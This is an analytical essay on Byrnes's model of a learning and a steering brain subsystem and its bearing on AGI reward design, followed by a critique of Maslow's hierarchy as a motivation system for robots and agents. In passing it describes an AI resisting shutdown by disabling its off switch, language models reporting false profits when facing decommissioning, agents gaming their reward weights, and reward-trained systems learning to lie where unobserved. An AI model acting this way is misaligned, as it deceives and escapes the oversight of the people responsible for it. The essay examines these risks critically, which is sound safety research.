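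*"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and it becomes useful only through learning within the animal's life. A blank flash drive is similar because it holds nothing useful until someone writes to it. So is an artificial neural network that starts with random settings. Byrnes argues that the whole cortex, including the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, learns from scratch, as does the striatum, a region beneath the cortex. Together they make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum adds about 10%.

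Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch is weaker than the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. The genome still supplies the rules for learning, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. By his definition, the cortex could run 50,000 different learning procedures in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch. Learned behaviour can also be innate in the everyday sense. Byrnes imagines a bird that can judge a good song from birth but doesn't know how to produce one. It learns to sing by trial and error, and most people would still call the song instinctive.

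The Steering Subsystem changes with experience too, but in small, specific ways. Mice have a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes them more aggressive if they keep winning fights. Byrnes compares this to a program that keeps a single running tally, whereas the Learning Subsystem has billions or trillions of adjustable settings.

### The mouse and the dark shape

A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird diving at it. The mouse can't learn this by trial and error, because the first error may kill it. Mice therefore have a brainstem detector for such shapes, connected directly to a circuit that makes them run.

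Mice also have a visual cortex, but Byrnes argues that the detector couldn't be there. The visual cortex learns patterns from what the mouse sees. It may learn to recognize expanding dark shapes, but nothing determines in advance which neurons will respond to them, so the genome can't specify how to connect those neurons to the circuit that makes the mouse run. An inherited reaction needs an inherited detector, in a part of the brain that doesn't learn from scratch. For vision, that part is the superior colliculus, in the brainstem.

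The smell of one particular tree poses the opposite problem, because recognising it may be useful but no animal could have inherited a detector for it. So an animal needs two sets of sensory equipment, and Byrnes finds a second set for taste and smell as well. The neuroscientist David Linden cites this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design, but Byrnes says he would build it into an AGI. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement, in which odour signals go both to a learning centre called the mushroom body and to a separate region called the lateral horn.

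The brainstem can make a mouse run without the cortex. For more flexible behaviour, it sends rewards, and the cortex learns how to get them. A squirrel's cortex and a person's learn in broadly similar ways. Byrnes thinks they learn different things largely because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards social status, though he says this is oversimplified.

A scientist may feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a colleague, but the genome can't specify which neurons will come to represent colleagues. Adam Marblestone uses this example in the magazine Asterisk to introduce Byrnes's solution to this problem, a set of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one response of the Steering Subsystem, such as goosebumps or crying. The connections that help it predict that response grow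 stronger, and the others weaken.

Byrnes gives a simpler example in *Reward Function Design* (2025). An innate detector can register a big spider only while the spider is in view. If nothing else triggered the alarm, you could see a spider, close your eyes and feel better. But an assessor that has learned to predict the alarm will also respond to the thought of a spider nearby, because seeing a spider and thinking about one involve many of the same ideas. The Steering Subsystem then produces a real alarm with no spider in sight.

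Marblestone, who has worked on related theories since 2016, finds this promising but says neither the biology nor the algorithm is complete. He thinks testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

### What Byrnes keeps from the triune brain

Byrnes admits that his model resembles MacLean's discredited theory. He keeps the idea that a small, mostly innate part of the brain directs a much larger and more flexible part. He drops the evolutionary order, because in his account both subsystems are older than vertebrates and have grown enormously since. He also drops the terms "old brain" and "new brain", which Hawkins kept.

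He groups the parts differently as well:

| Part of the brain | MacLean's layer | Byrnes's subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | Reptilian, in many accounts | Steering |
| Basal ganglia | Reptilian | Mostly Learning |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic | Steering |
| Hippocampus and amygdala | Limbic | Learning |
| Neocortex | Neocortical | Learning |

Byrnes's model splits MacLean's limbic system, supposedly the seat of emotion, between the two subsystems and places most of MacLean's "reptile brain" in the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes also rejects the moral ranking usually attached to MacLean's layers, since he traces both compassion and hunger to the Steering Subsystem.

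Byrnes supports the model by pointing out that the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, takes up a much larger share of the brain in people than in crocodiles or frogs. He concludes that flexible intelligence requires a greatly enlarged Learning Subsystem. However, the telencephalon only roughly matches the Learning Subsystem. It includes the pallidum, which Byrnes moved out of the Learning Subsystem in 2024, and excludes the cerebellum, which he considers part of it.

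### Three categories of drive

In a machine built this way, programmers would write the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes sorts the innate drives they could include into three categories.

Category A contains whatever a system needs to become generally intelligent. Curiosity is the most likely example. A machine that knows nothing can't work out that information is useful for a goal such as designing a solar cell, so something has to push it to explore. Once it understands the world, it will look for useful information without any special drive. Curiosity alone might leave it studying the shapes of clouds forever, so it may also need a drive to attend to people and language. Human newborns seem to have a similar brainstem mechanism that directs their attention to faces.

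Category B is everything else in the human Steering Subsystem, including hunger, disgust and the fear of spiders. The parts important for safety are the social instincts behind love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of justice.

Category C is anything else a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

Byrnes expects developers to include the drives in category A, because their machines won't work without them, and some from category C, because those are the obvious way to get a machine to do a job. Nobody knows how the brain produces the social instincts in category B, and developers don't need them to build something impressive. By default, the first brain-like AGI would be very capable and have no concern for human welfare. To avoid this, researchers would have to find out how the social instincts work, or invent a safe substitute, and then persuade developers to use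 the result.

This conclusion depends on two claims. One is that general intelligence doesn't require social instincts. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, do science and answer quiz questions about ethics, but aren't motivated by the answers. He also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient called SM who has no amygdala. All of them have general intelligence, but their social drives differ greatly.

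But each of these people has most of the usual human drives. Even sociopaths, as Byrnes says, are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. The examples suggest that no single social instinct is essential, but they don't show that a mind could develop normally with none of them. The weaker result is still nearly enough to support his warning, because the instincts that sociopaths lack are the ones developers would most want a powerful machine to have.

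Byrnes also claims that intelligence alone won't supply the missing motives. If someone says you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you can keep asking why until the answer appeals to something you already care about. Byrnes thinks ethical arguments work the same way, and that a machine without social drives would have nothing for them to appeal to. It might behave well to win allies, but only while it needed them. *New version of intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2026) adds the example of MuZero, a game-playing program. If programmers set its reward to zero in all circumstances, it will make random moves forever and never start to pursue justice. This argument is persuasive for a system that learns its goals entirely from reward, but a system that learns by copying people is a different case.

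### Reward function design

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that almost nobody studies how to write a reward function. He reckons that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the cortex learns and mostly ignore the hypothalamus.

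Small changes to a reward function can have huge effects. AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If its programmers had swapped the two numbers, it would have become very good at losing.

Choosing the right rewards is harder outside a board game. In practice, a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught, because the training procedure can only punish the lies it detects, and this could train a skilful liar. Byrnes calls rewards "behaviourist" if they depend only on what an observer could see from outside, and he thinks a capable enough system trained on them will learn to misbehave where nobody will notice.

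People are an exception, at least some of the time, because they can feel proud or ashamed when nobody is watching. Byrnes attributes this to what he calls Approval Reward. If you are wearing jeans your friends like, imagining that they can see you gives you a little of the pleasure of their approval. He guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day. The reward depends on what the person is thinking, so it doesn't require an audience. A designer might do something similar by basing part of a machine's reward on its internal activity. But if the method for reading that activity makes mistakes, the machine could learn to exploit those too.

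A good reward function might still not produce the intended goals. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though their innate reward system would find it highly rewarding. Their learned values differ from the reward that trained them. This is wise in a person, but in a machine it means that programmers can't predict its future goals just by reading the code. They could keep training the machine's desires to match the reward more closely, but then it may exploit every error in the reward function. If they stop early, they can't be sure what it wants or how its desires will change in new situations. Byrnes calls these problems over-sculpting and under-sculpting, and says he has no elegant solution.

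This is still a research programme rather than a method. Byrnes gives it four stars out of five among the projects he recommends, and five for work aimed narrowly at alignment. When a reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* asked about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour, Byrnes welcomed it as one of the ideas the field should contain. He returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

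### New evidence from the hypothalamus and brainstem

In 2023, several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sort neurons into types by the genes they use. Chen and Macosko (2026) point out in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the greatest variety is deep in the brain, in regions that include the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists had often expected the cortex to have the most, since it does the most sophisticated work. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum largely repeat the same types.

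Chen and Macosko express the difference as a scaling law. The number of cell types in a region grows roughly as N^k, where N is its number of neurons. They find that k is below 1 in the learning regions, so a region with twice as many neurons has fewer than twice as many cell types. In the steering regions k is above 1, so a region with twice as many neurons has more than twice as many types. They explain this with Byrnes's two subsystems. A learner can gain capacity by adding copies of the same circuit, while each innate behaviour needs its own machinery. Even swallowing requires a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing to keep food out of the lungs.

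The pattern fits the model well, but it doesn't test the most disputed claim, that the cortex starts from scratch. Brain tissue made of the same types of cells could still start out with different information stored in it. Many of the specialised cells may also run reflexes like swallowing and have little to do with rewards. The thalamus is another complication, because it lies in one of the highly varied regions but appears on neither of Chen and Macosko's lists, and Byrnes thinks one of its main jobs is to help the cortex learn.

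Chen and Macosko also thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the subsystems and for helping with the writing. They thank Marblestone too, who cites one of Chen's atlases as support for Byrnes's theory. The cell counts don't depend on that theory, but this interpretation of them comes from a small group of people who have been talking to one another.

Experiments on particular circuits are more direct evidence that social motives have innate roots. Marblestone describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse has company again. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of neurons in the same region that controls mating. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame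 or extreme generosity. Stimulation at one point can affect distant parts of the brain, so these cases don't prove that shame originates where the electrode was.

Songbirds provide some evidence for rewards that depend on internal comparisons. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. No simple detector could do this, since the reward depends on a learned song and on the social situation. This makes an arrangement like Thought Assessors more plausible, though it doesn't show that they exist.

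### How much the cortex may already contain

Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think the mind has many specialised, evolved modules, and Byrnes expects they would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Others compare evolution to the first stage of training a neural network. On this view, each baby starts with a cortex that can already do something useful.

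Studies of newborns are hard to interpret as tests of Byrnes's model. A 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, which Byrnes cites, supports him. It argues that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, head or limbs at birth, and that researchers often credit the cortex with what the brainstem does. Some famous results are in doubt. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, because babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. An ability that appears at three months may be learned, since a baby of that age has been awake for about four million seconds.

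Byrnes's most concrete argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals before passing them on. An adult's cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, seems too small to specify every connection. Comparable cells in genetically identical fruit flies have different connections. If the mixing is random, whatever receives the mixed signals has to learn how to use them. This argument is good for the cerebellum and the hippocampus but less conclusive for the cortex, because only some cortical areas have such cells and a genome too small to specify every connection could still specify a rough template for a face.

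Byrnes says he is confident mainly because he has spent years assuming the hypothesis is true and using it to explain other facts about the brain, and the explanations keep working out. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, but weaker than a successful prediction that could have failed, because an inventive theorist can usually find an explanation that fits.

Another objection is that the cortex isn't uniform. In 2016, Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 areas, and some parts have three layers of cells while others have six or more. Byrnes replies that these are variations on a single learning method. Three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex, which would be strange if they ran unrelated procedures. He adds that some infants recover fully from brain damage, so intelligence can't require every detail of the original layout.

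If Byrnes is wrong about this and the human cortex does contain some innate social knowledge, his warning still holds, because engineers who copied only the cortex's learning method would leave that knowledge out too, and the machine would still lack human motives. But copying the circuits in the hypothalamus would no longer be enough to supply them. A similar problem could arise even if he is right. The forum post *Brain-inspired LLM alignment* suggests that crude signals work in people because the learner evolved alongside them and has a bias toward drawing the right lessons. A learner built differently might learn something else from the same signals.

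### Applying the model to language models

Byrnes calls language models "officially off-topic". His brain model describes systems that get their goals from reward, but he thinks language models get most of their abilities from imitating human writing. A language model that learns to continue a polite conversation will pick up politeness without anyone designing a drive for it. So the default outcome that worries Byrnes, a capable machine with no human-like motives, doesn't apply in the same way. He accepts that language models can arguably follow instructions in a common-sense way, but doesn't think the method will transfer to brain-like AGI.

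This limits how far the brain model applies to current systems. Marblestone says that if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's account of the brain won't be very relevant to AI safety. But developers also train these models with rewards, and Byrnes's concerns become more relevant as more of the models' ability comes from that training. Byrnes says his argument about behaviourist rewards would apply equally to a future language model whose competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. A commenter on his 2025 proposal thinks the argument is already relevant, since imitation gives a model a range of possible behaviours and reinforcement selects among them.

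Chen and Macosko suggest that language models are like a learning subsystem without a proper steering subsystem, with a thin layer of human preferences added at the end. They think a richer set of competing drives might help. It might, but it wouldn't guarantee good behaviour. Chen and Macosko also describe how sugar and social media exploit the drives that people already have.

*Brain-inspired LLM alignment* tries to apply Byrnes's whole brain model to a language model. The language model proposes several "thoughts", each about a sentence long. Extra outputs on the network act as the Thought Assessors, and each scores a thought on one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. A simple function acts as the Steering Subsystem and combines the scores into one number. The system adds the best thought to its working text if the number is positive, and acts on that thought only if the number is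 very high. The paper proposes training the scoring outputs from an early stage, using labels written by other AI systems, because of doubts that later fine-tuning can reliably fix a model's character.

The proposal is a clear sketch, but it has no results and keeps little of the brain model. The mouse needed a Steering Subsystem because that subsystem could detect a bird independently, but the steering function here has no senses of its own and never corrects the assessors while the system is running. The author's summary describes the design in ordinary engineering terms, as several reward models, a formula for combining them and a choice of the best candidate. If the design worked, comparing it with a system that had the same scoring added only after training would show whether starting early had helped, but it wouldn't tell us much about the hypothalamus.

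### The limbic grounding proposal

Byrnes would put the steering inside the machine, while the forum post *Alignment as Neural Integration* (2026) leaves it in the human user. The post describes AI as a new cognitive layer, much as Musk described phones and laptops, and argues that this layer should be governed by people's emotions and basic motives, an arrangement it calls limbic grounding.

The post starts from Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that emotional signals mark how much each option matters to us. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can still reason logically but make disastrous decisions in everyday life. The post infers that a person is "a limbic system driving a cortex", and that an AI resembles a cortex with nothing to drive it. It adds that the anterior cingulate cortex detects conflicts between plans and motives, while a chat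 window only passes messages back and forth. The post therefore recommends shaping an AI's internal representations with human values throughout its development, and designing interfaces that keep a lasting record of a user's values and check the AI's output against it.

The post acknowledges that neuroscientists have abandoned the triune brain model and calls its own division a functional simplification. But it still describes alignment as keeping "newer, more powerful layers" accountable to older systems. This matters more for some parts of the proposal than for others.

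The practical recommendations hardly depend on the layered-brain model. Engineers could build the interface, or introduce values earlier in training, and compare the results with those of ordinary systems. The prediction that values added late will be fragile relies more on the brain analogy, which is weak. Damasio's patients lost a connection that their brains had developed around, so their cases provide little evidence about a machine that never had one. The damaged region is also part of the cortex, so these patients fit poorly with a contrast between an emotional limbic system and a reasoning cortex.

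The call to preserve "limbic authority" depends most on the layers. People want AI to keep honest accounts or find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, for example, and these goals involve concepts that a person has to learn. If Byrnes is right, no innate circuit could check whether the AI had achieved them. The authority would have to belong to the whole person, including the cortex, so the word "limbic" would add nothing to the familiar idea that AI should answer to people.

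A commenter on the post raises a further problem. The brain's two systems evolved in the same body, so neither can survive without the other. A sufficiently advanced AI might be able to run a civilisation without people, and it would then lack this reason to cooperate with them.

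## Maslow's hierarchy of needs as a motivation system for agents

Byrnes thinks somebody will have to choose a machine's innate drives, but he has no finished list of them. Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs looks like such a list because it puts a handful of human needs in order, which is roughly what a programmer wants from a motivation system. In 2020, roboticists began using it to decide what a robot should attend to first, and in 2025 another group used it to give simulated city residents reasons to go out.

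### What Maslow claimed

In *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), Maslow described five sets of needs. Physiological needs such as hunger and thirst come first, followed by safety, love, esteem and self-actualization, the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming. He thought that someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will most probably want food more than the rest. Once that person has enough to eat, hunger stops motivating them and safety becomes the main concern, and so on through the list.

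Maslow based his theory mainly on clinical experience and presented it as a framework that later research would have to support. He wrote that a need can emerge before a person has fully met the one below it, and that most people have partly met all five. He supposed, using figures he called arbitrary, that the average citizen had met 85% of their physiological needs, 70% of their needs for safety, 50% for love, 40% for esteem and 10% for self-actualization. He also held that most behaviour serves several needs at once, as when people eat for comfort as well as to fill their stomachs.

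Maslow listed seven kinds of exception to the usual order of needs. Some people put self-esteem before love, and some creative people keep creating while their basic needs go unmet. Long unemployment can lower a person's ambitions until he is content just to have enough food. Someone who has never gone hungry may think little of food and quit a job to keep his self-respect, then be willing to take it back after starving for six months. Maslow also included martyrs, who give up everything for an ideal.

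Another exception on the list makes the theory hard to test. Maslow meant the order to apply to what people want and didn't claim they would act on it. If a hungry man gives away his bread, he may still have wanted the bread most. Engineers can't use this defence, because they care about a robot's motivation only for its effect on what the robot does.

Maslow also wanted a theory centred on human beings. He complained that psychologists had generalised from rats, which have few motives other than physiological ones, and he rejected hunger as a model for motivation in general.

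### The pyramid and the tests of its order

Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard found no pyramid in Maslow's published work or archives (*Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?*, 2019). They trace its rise to people who taught and advised managers. The management theorist Douglas McGregor used the hierarchy in a 1957 address, where he credited Maslow and admitted that he was overgeneralising. A management magazine then sent 30,000 readers a version that left out the admission and Maslow's name. In the same year, Keith Davis drew the needs as steps up a right-angled triangle, and in the 1960s Charles McDermid promoted the pyramid as a tool for consultants. Other writers drew a ladder, which was common until the 1980s.

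The pyramid shape suggests that people finish one level before they start the next. Bridgman and colleagues blame McGregor for this idea, and also for the idea that a satisfied need stops motivating people. They are a little generous to Maslow on the second point, since he made that claim in his own paper, although he softened it later in the text.

Early attempts to validate Maslow's theory, in the 1960s, have been called disappointing. In a well-known 1976 review, Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell examined ten studies of whether people's answers about their needs fall into Maslow's groups, and three that asked people to rank the needs. They found only partial support for a hierarchy. Studies that followed people over time gave no support to the claim that satisfying one need activates the next.

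In 2011, Louis Tay and Ed Diener published a much larger study using survey data from about 60,000 people in 123 countries. People whose needs were met reported greater well-being in all regions of the study. But the benefit of meeting one need was largely independent of whether the others had been met, so friends and respect were also good for people who lacked food or safety. This isn't quite a test of Maslow's theory, because a hungry person could be happier for having friends and still want food most. It does suggest that his list of needs is better supported than his ordering of them, which robot designers borrow when they require low needs to be met before high ones count.

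### Qin Yang's robots

The roboticist Qin Yang has developed the idea furthest. In a design for teams of robots, Yang (2020), in *Hierarchical Needs Based Self-Adaptive Framework For Cooperative Multi-Robot System*, gave each robot five levels of need:

1. Safety, such as avoiding collisions and attacks.
2. Basic needs, such as energy and time.
3. Capability, meaning whether the robot can do what the task requires.
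4. Teamwork.
5. Self-upgrade, meaning learning from experience.

A robot has to satisfy the lower levels before it can attend to the higher ones. If its battery runs out, for example, it must recharge before finishing its task. Yang notes that the first two levels reverse Maslow's order, in which physiological needs come before safety.

The robots also use the needs to settle disputes. Each robot first exchanges messages with its neighbours until they all have the same information, then plans which task to join, where to stand around it and what route to take. The robots plan separately, so two may claim the same place. To resolve this, each robot sorts the robots into a queue by the first criterion on a list, such as low battery, and compares its queue with the others' queues. If the queues differ, the robots sort again by the next criterion and repeat this until all the queues match.

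Suppose three robots have batteries at 40%, 70% and 70%. The first goes to the front of the queue, but the other two are tied, so the team needs a second criterion. The robots then choose places in order, so the one with the weakest battery can save energy by taking the nearest place. Robots that would collide on the way use a similar queue to decide which moves and which stops.

Yang tested this in simulation with 20 robots and three tasks, using four ways of sorting the queue: high battery first, low battery first, and task priority followed by either battery order. When all the tasks were known from the start, sorting by task priority and then by low battery worked best. When tasks arrived one after another, the two methods that favoured low batteries did best, with average costs of about 56, against 63 and 64 for the two that favoured high batteries. Negotiation used almost a third of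 the energy in the first set of trials.

Yang concludes that cooperation based on needs outperformed the best existing method. But that method relied on a central auctioneer, so the researchers had to adapt it to their own negotiation system before comparing the two. The experiments also compared ways of sorting robots but never changed the order of the five needs. The robots were identical, so the capability level had little effect, and the experiments left out the two highest levels. The results show that letting robots with weak batteries choose first can save energy, but that sensible rule doesn't depend on Maslow's hierarchy. In the first trials, the best queue put the task ahead of the battery, although the hierarchy puts energy first because it is a lower-level need.

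A second simulation, in *Needs-driven Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation in Rescue Missions* (Yang and Parasuraman, 2020), applied the needs to rescue work. Each robot followed a behaviour tree, a kind of flow chart that checks conditions in a fixed order. Large ground robots could carry eight people per trip, while flying robots could see the whole map but carry only one person. A robot whose battery fell below 30% left to charge for ten seconds. Over ten five-minute trials, a mixed team that cooperated rescued more people, and used less energy per person rescued, than either type alone or a mixed team that didn't cooperate.

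However, the researchers had assumed that help from the flying robots would double the ground robots' speed, which gave the cooperating team a large advantage from the start. They compared different kinds of team, all with the same hierarchy of needs.

### From levels to weights

Yang later wrote the levels as equations. In Yang (2023), in *Hierarchical Needs-driven Agent Learning Systems*, the formula for a robot's basic needs is

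N_b = Σ B_i × P(B_i | X, T, N_s)

Here B_i is the value of one feature, such as the energy level, and P is its probability given the robot's situation X, its task T and the result for its safety needs, N_s. Capability needs depend on N_b in the same way, and so on upward. Each level depends on the one below, but the lower level doesn't have to be fully satisfied first. If a robot is fairly safe, its basic needs can already have some influence, which is closer to what Maslow wrote than the original levels were. The paper has no experiments testing whether this works better.

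The next version dropped the levels altogether. Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, still cites Maslow, but makes the reward a weighted sum:

R = n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + n_ku_k

Each u is how much an action contributed to one need, and each n is the weight the agent gives that need. The agent learns the weights along with its behaviour. Yang tested this in four scenarios based on the shooting game Doom. The needs were health, ammunition, a reward set by the game and the number of enemies killed. All four weights started at 0.25.

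In three of the scenarios, one version of the agent came to give nearly all the weight to killing enemies and almost none to its own health. In the fourth, where it had to reach a green vest at the end of a corridor, the weights settled at about 0.6 for the vest and 0.4 for killing. Yang compares the first result to the bravery of a human hero and suggests that the agent had learned to survive by eliminating threats.

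Another explanation is that an agent that can choose what counts toward its reward has a reason to choose whatever it already scores well on. Suppose an attack scores 1 for killing, −0.4 for health, −0.2 for ammunition and 0.2 for the game's reward. With equal weights of 0.25, the attack earns a reward of 0.15. If the agent moves all the weight to killing, the same attack earns a reward of 1, although nothing in the game has changed.

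Yang reports that these agents generally scored higher than standard ones, but most of the standard agents had to keep all their weights at 0.25. If the scores are the weighted rewards, some of the improvement may come from changing the weights rather than from playing better. Scoring every agent with the same fixed weights would be an easy way to check.

### Simulating people

Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, used Maslow for a different purpose. They wanted language model agents to move around a city as real people do, and people usually go somewhere because they need something. Their formula for a physiological need is

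N_t = min{N_max, N_(t−1) + Inc_t − ΔN_(t−1)}

N_t is the strength of the need at time t, N_(t−1) is its strength one step earlier, and N_max is its maximum strength. Inc_t is how much the need grows naturally during the step, and ΔN_(t−1) is how much the agent's previous action satisfied it. The "min" caps the need's strength at N_max.

Suppose hunger runs from 0 to 1, starts at 0.40 and grows by 0.15 per step. The agent eats nothing until step 5, when it has a meal that reduces hunger by 0.80. The meal affects the calculation at step 6:

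| Step | Hunger before | Natural increase | Satisfied by the previous action | New hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.00 (the limit) |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The formula has a maximum but no minimum. If the agent ate the same meal when its hunger was only 0.20, the result would be −0.45, so a working program presumably also needs a minimum of zero.

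Yan and colleagues took this formula from the psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, in which an animal acts to reduce an unmet need. So the physiological part of their system, which is named after Maslow, uses the kind of hunger model that Maslow rejected as a guide to motivation in general.

For safety and social needs, a language model estimates how much each event changes the need. If a group rejects an agent, its social need might rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and seeing a friend might then reduce it to 0.4. Neither formula requires one need to be met before another. The agent lists possible actions for whichever need is active and scores each on how much it likes the action, what other people would think of it and how feasible it is. It then chooses the highest-scoring action. In the paper's example, a hungry agent rates cooking at home 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on these criteria, and eating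 at a restaurant 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, so it cooks.

To see whether the motivation module helped, the researchers compared their agents' movements with those recorded for 159 people in Beijing over seven days. The error in how widely the agents travelled was 0.023 with the module and 0.371 without it. The error in the number of places they visited each day was 0.038 with the module and 0.433 without it. The agents without the module also formed less realistic sequences of intentions.

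This is good evidence that agents need some model of motivation. But the ablation removed the whole module, so it doesn't show which part helped. Growing hunger alone might account for much of the improvement, since it gives an agent a reason to go out for lunch at a regular time. Act2Loc, a conventional method for generating travel patterns, came very close on the two measures of movement, with errors of 0.024 and 0.042, though it did much worse on intentions. Yan and colleagues, like Yang, never compared Maslow's order with another order, so we don't know whether agents with the same needs in a scrambled order would have done worse.

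A theory of human needs is at least the right kind of theory for simulating people. If Maslow was wrong about people, his mistakes should make the simulations less realistic, which researchers can check by comparing them with real people. A rescue robot has no natural needs for a theory to describe. When Yang moved safety ahead of energy, the new order could therefore be judged only by whether it was safe and made the robots more useful.

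*MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses Maslow more modestly, to sort questions about human motives. It contains 200 short scenarios about people, with three questions about each. A model has to infer someone's motive from their behaviour, predict their behaviour from their motive, and work out both from the situation alone. The researchers used Maslow's five levels, and 16 finer desires within them, to help cover a wide range of motives. Of the 29 models they tested, GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored highest, at 80.89%. Models had particular trouble with love and belonging, and asking them to reason step by step usually lowered their scores.

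Newer models may score much higher, but this wouldn't confirm the hierarchy, because the scores don't depend on the order of the levels. The test measures whether a model's answers match those that human annotators accepted, and a model can predict that a lonely person will phone a friend without being lonely itself.

### When the machine's needs come first

Giving a robot needs of its own creates a safety problem, because its needs can conflict with those of its users. For example, a hospital robot might have ten minutes to fetch a drug for a patient. Its battery is at 28%, and the round trip would use 5%. But the robot has to satisfy its need for energy before it can help anyone, so when its battery is below 30%, it charges for twenty minutes. The drug arrives too late, even though the robot had enough charge for the trip.

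The robot calculated correctly, but under strict levels it never compares its battery with the patient's health, so it would make the same choice however sick the patient was. With a weighted sum, the designer could count each percentage point of battery as one point and a prompt delivery as 50. The robot would then deliver promptly, giving up 5 points to gain 50. Weights have their own dangers, as the Doom agents suggest, but fixed weights at least let a large benefit to a person outweigh a small loss to the robot.

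A robot with no needs of its own would still look after its battery. If its only goal was to deliver medicine and it had 3% charge left, it would recharge before a trip that used 5%, because otherwise it would stop on the way. A separate need for energy may still help a robot that plans badly, but it changes little for one that plans well, except when charging is bad for the users.

The problem is more serious if the robot's need for security includes staying switched on. Byrnes's coffee robot would disable its off switch only if this improved its chance of delivering the coffee. A robot that put its own security first would disable the switch even if doing so ruined the coffee, because self-protection would be a goal in itself.

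Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Symmetrical Reality*, come close to recommending Maslow's hierarchy as a motivation system for agents. They discuss people and AI agents living together in a mixture of physical and virtual worlds, and they adapt Maslow's five human needs into three for AI: existence, then the ability to interact, then trust and cooperation. They write that an agent "must take every possible action to maintain its existence", unless doing so violates AI ethics or other fundamental principles.

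Nearly all of the proposal's safety depends on that exception, and they don't explain how to build it. They do say that the list is only an initial hypothesis and that some AI may have no needs at all. But if designers can choose an AI's needs, it is odd to put cooperation with people last merely because esteem and self-actualization come last in Maslow's hierarchy. In Lu and colleagues' accounting experiment, language models facing decommissioning often reported false profits, and a built-in need to exist seems unlikely to reduce this behavior.

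Yang's robots are safer than this in principle, because Yang and Parasuraman say that the lowest level should guarantee human safety, ahead of the robot's battery. They also suggest a way for people to interrupt a robot and give it emergency work. But the same level covers the robot's own safety, and Yang later added the safety of other friendly agents. The hierarchy ranks safety above energy but doesn't specify what a robot should do when it can protect a person only by damaging itself. The designer has to decide that separately, along with whether an order to stop overrides every level. An easy improvement would be to put human safety on its own level below all the robot's needs, so that it takes priority over them, though this would leave little of Maslow's order.

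### Needs that can be satisfied

Giving machines needs they can satisfy, like those in Maslow's theory, is appealing because it could make them safer than rewards that can always grow. People who have eaten enough usually stop looking for food, and people with free time often watch television. Animals don't generally spend every spare hour gathering resources either. But a machine that gets more reward for every extra unit of something has no reason to stop collecting it.

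Suppose a robot needs three charged battery packs for its work and loses 0.01 points each time it fetches one. If every pack earns one point, the fourth is worth as much as the first, and the robot will keep fetching packs as long as it can find them. If only the first three earn points, it will stop at three, and it will have much less reason to take packs from other robots or to resist people who want to share them out.

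Unfortunately, the second robot may start collecting again if it can't be sure that the packs will work. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, and that the robot earns one point if at least three work. These are its chances of having enough:

| Packs collected | Chance that at least three work | Gain from the last pack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | |
| 4 | 94.8% | 21.9 points |
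| 5 | 99.1% | 4.4 points |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.7 points |

The gains are in percentage points, and the robot loses the equivalent of one point for each pack it fetches, so it will fetch five packs and leave the sixth. Without this penalty, it would always gain something from another pack, since it could never reach complete certainty. Limiting the reward helps a great deal, but the robot also needs either a penalty for further effort or a rule that makes it stop when the result is good enough.

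Needs also return after they are met. In Yan and colleagues' formula, hunger grows again after every meal, so an agent that can plan ahead has a reason to store food in advance. Maslow described similar behavior in people, counting savings accounts and insurance among the expressions of the need for safety. Someone who is safe today can still worry about next year, and a machine that plans for the next century could use up a lot of resources preparing for it.

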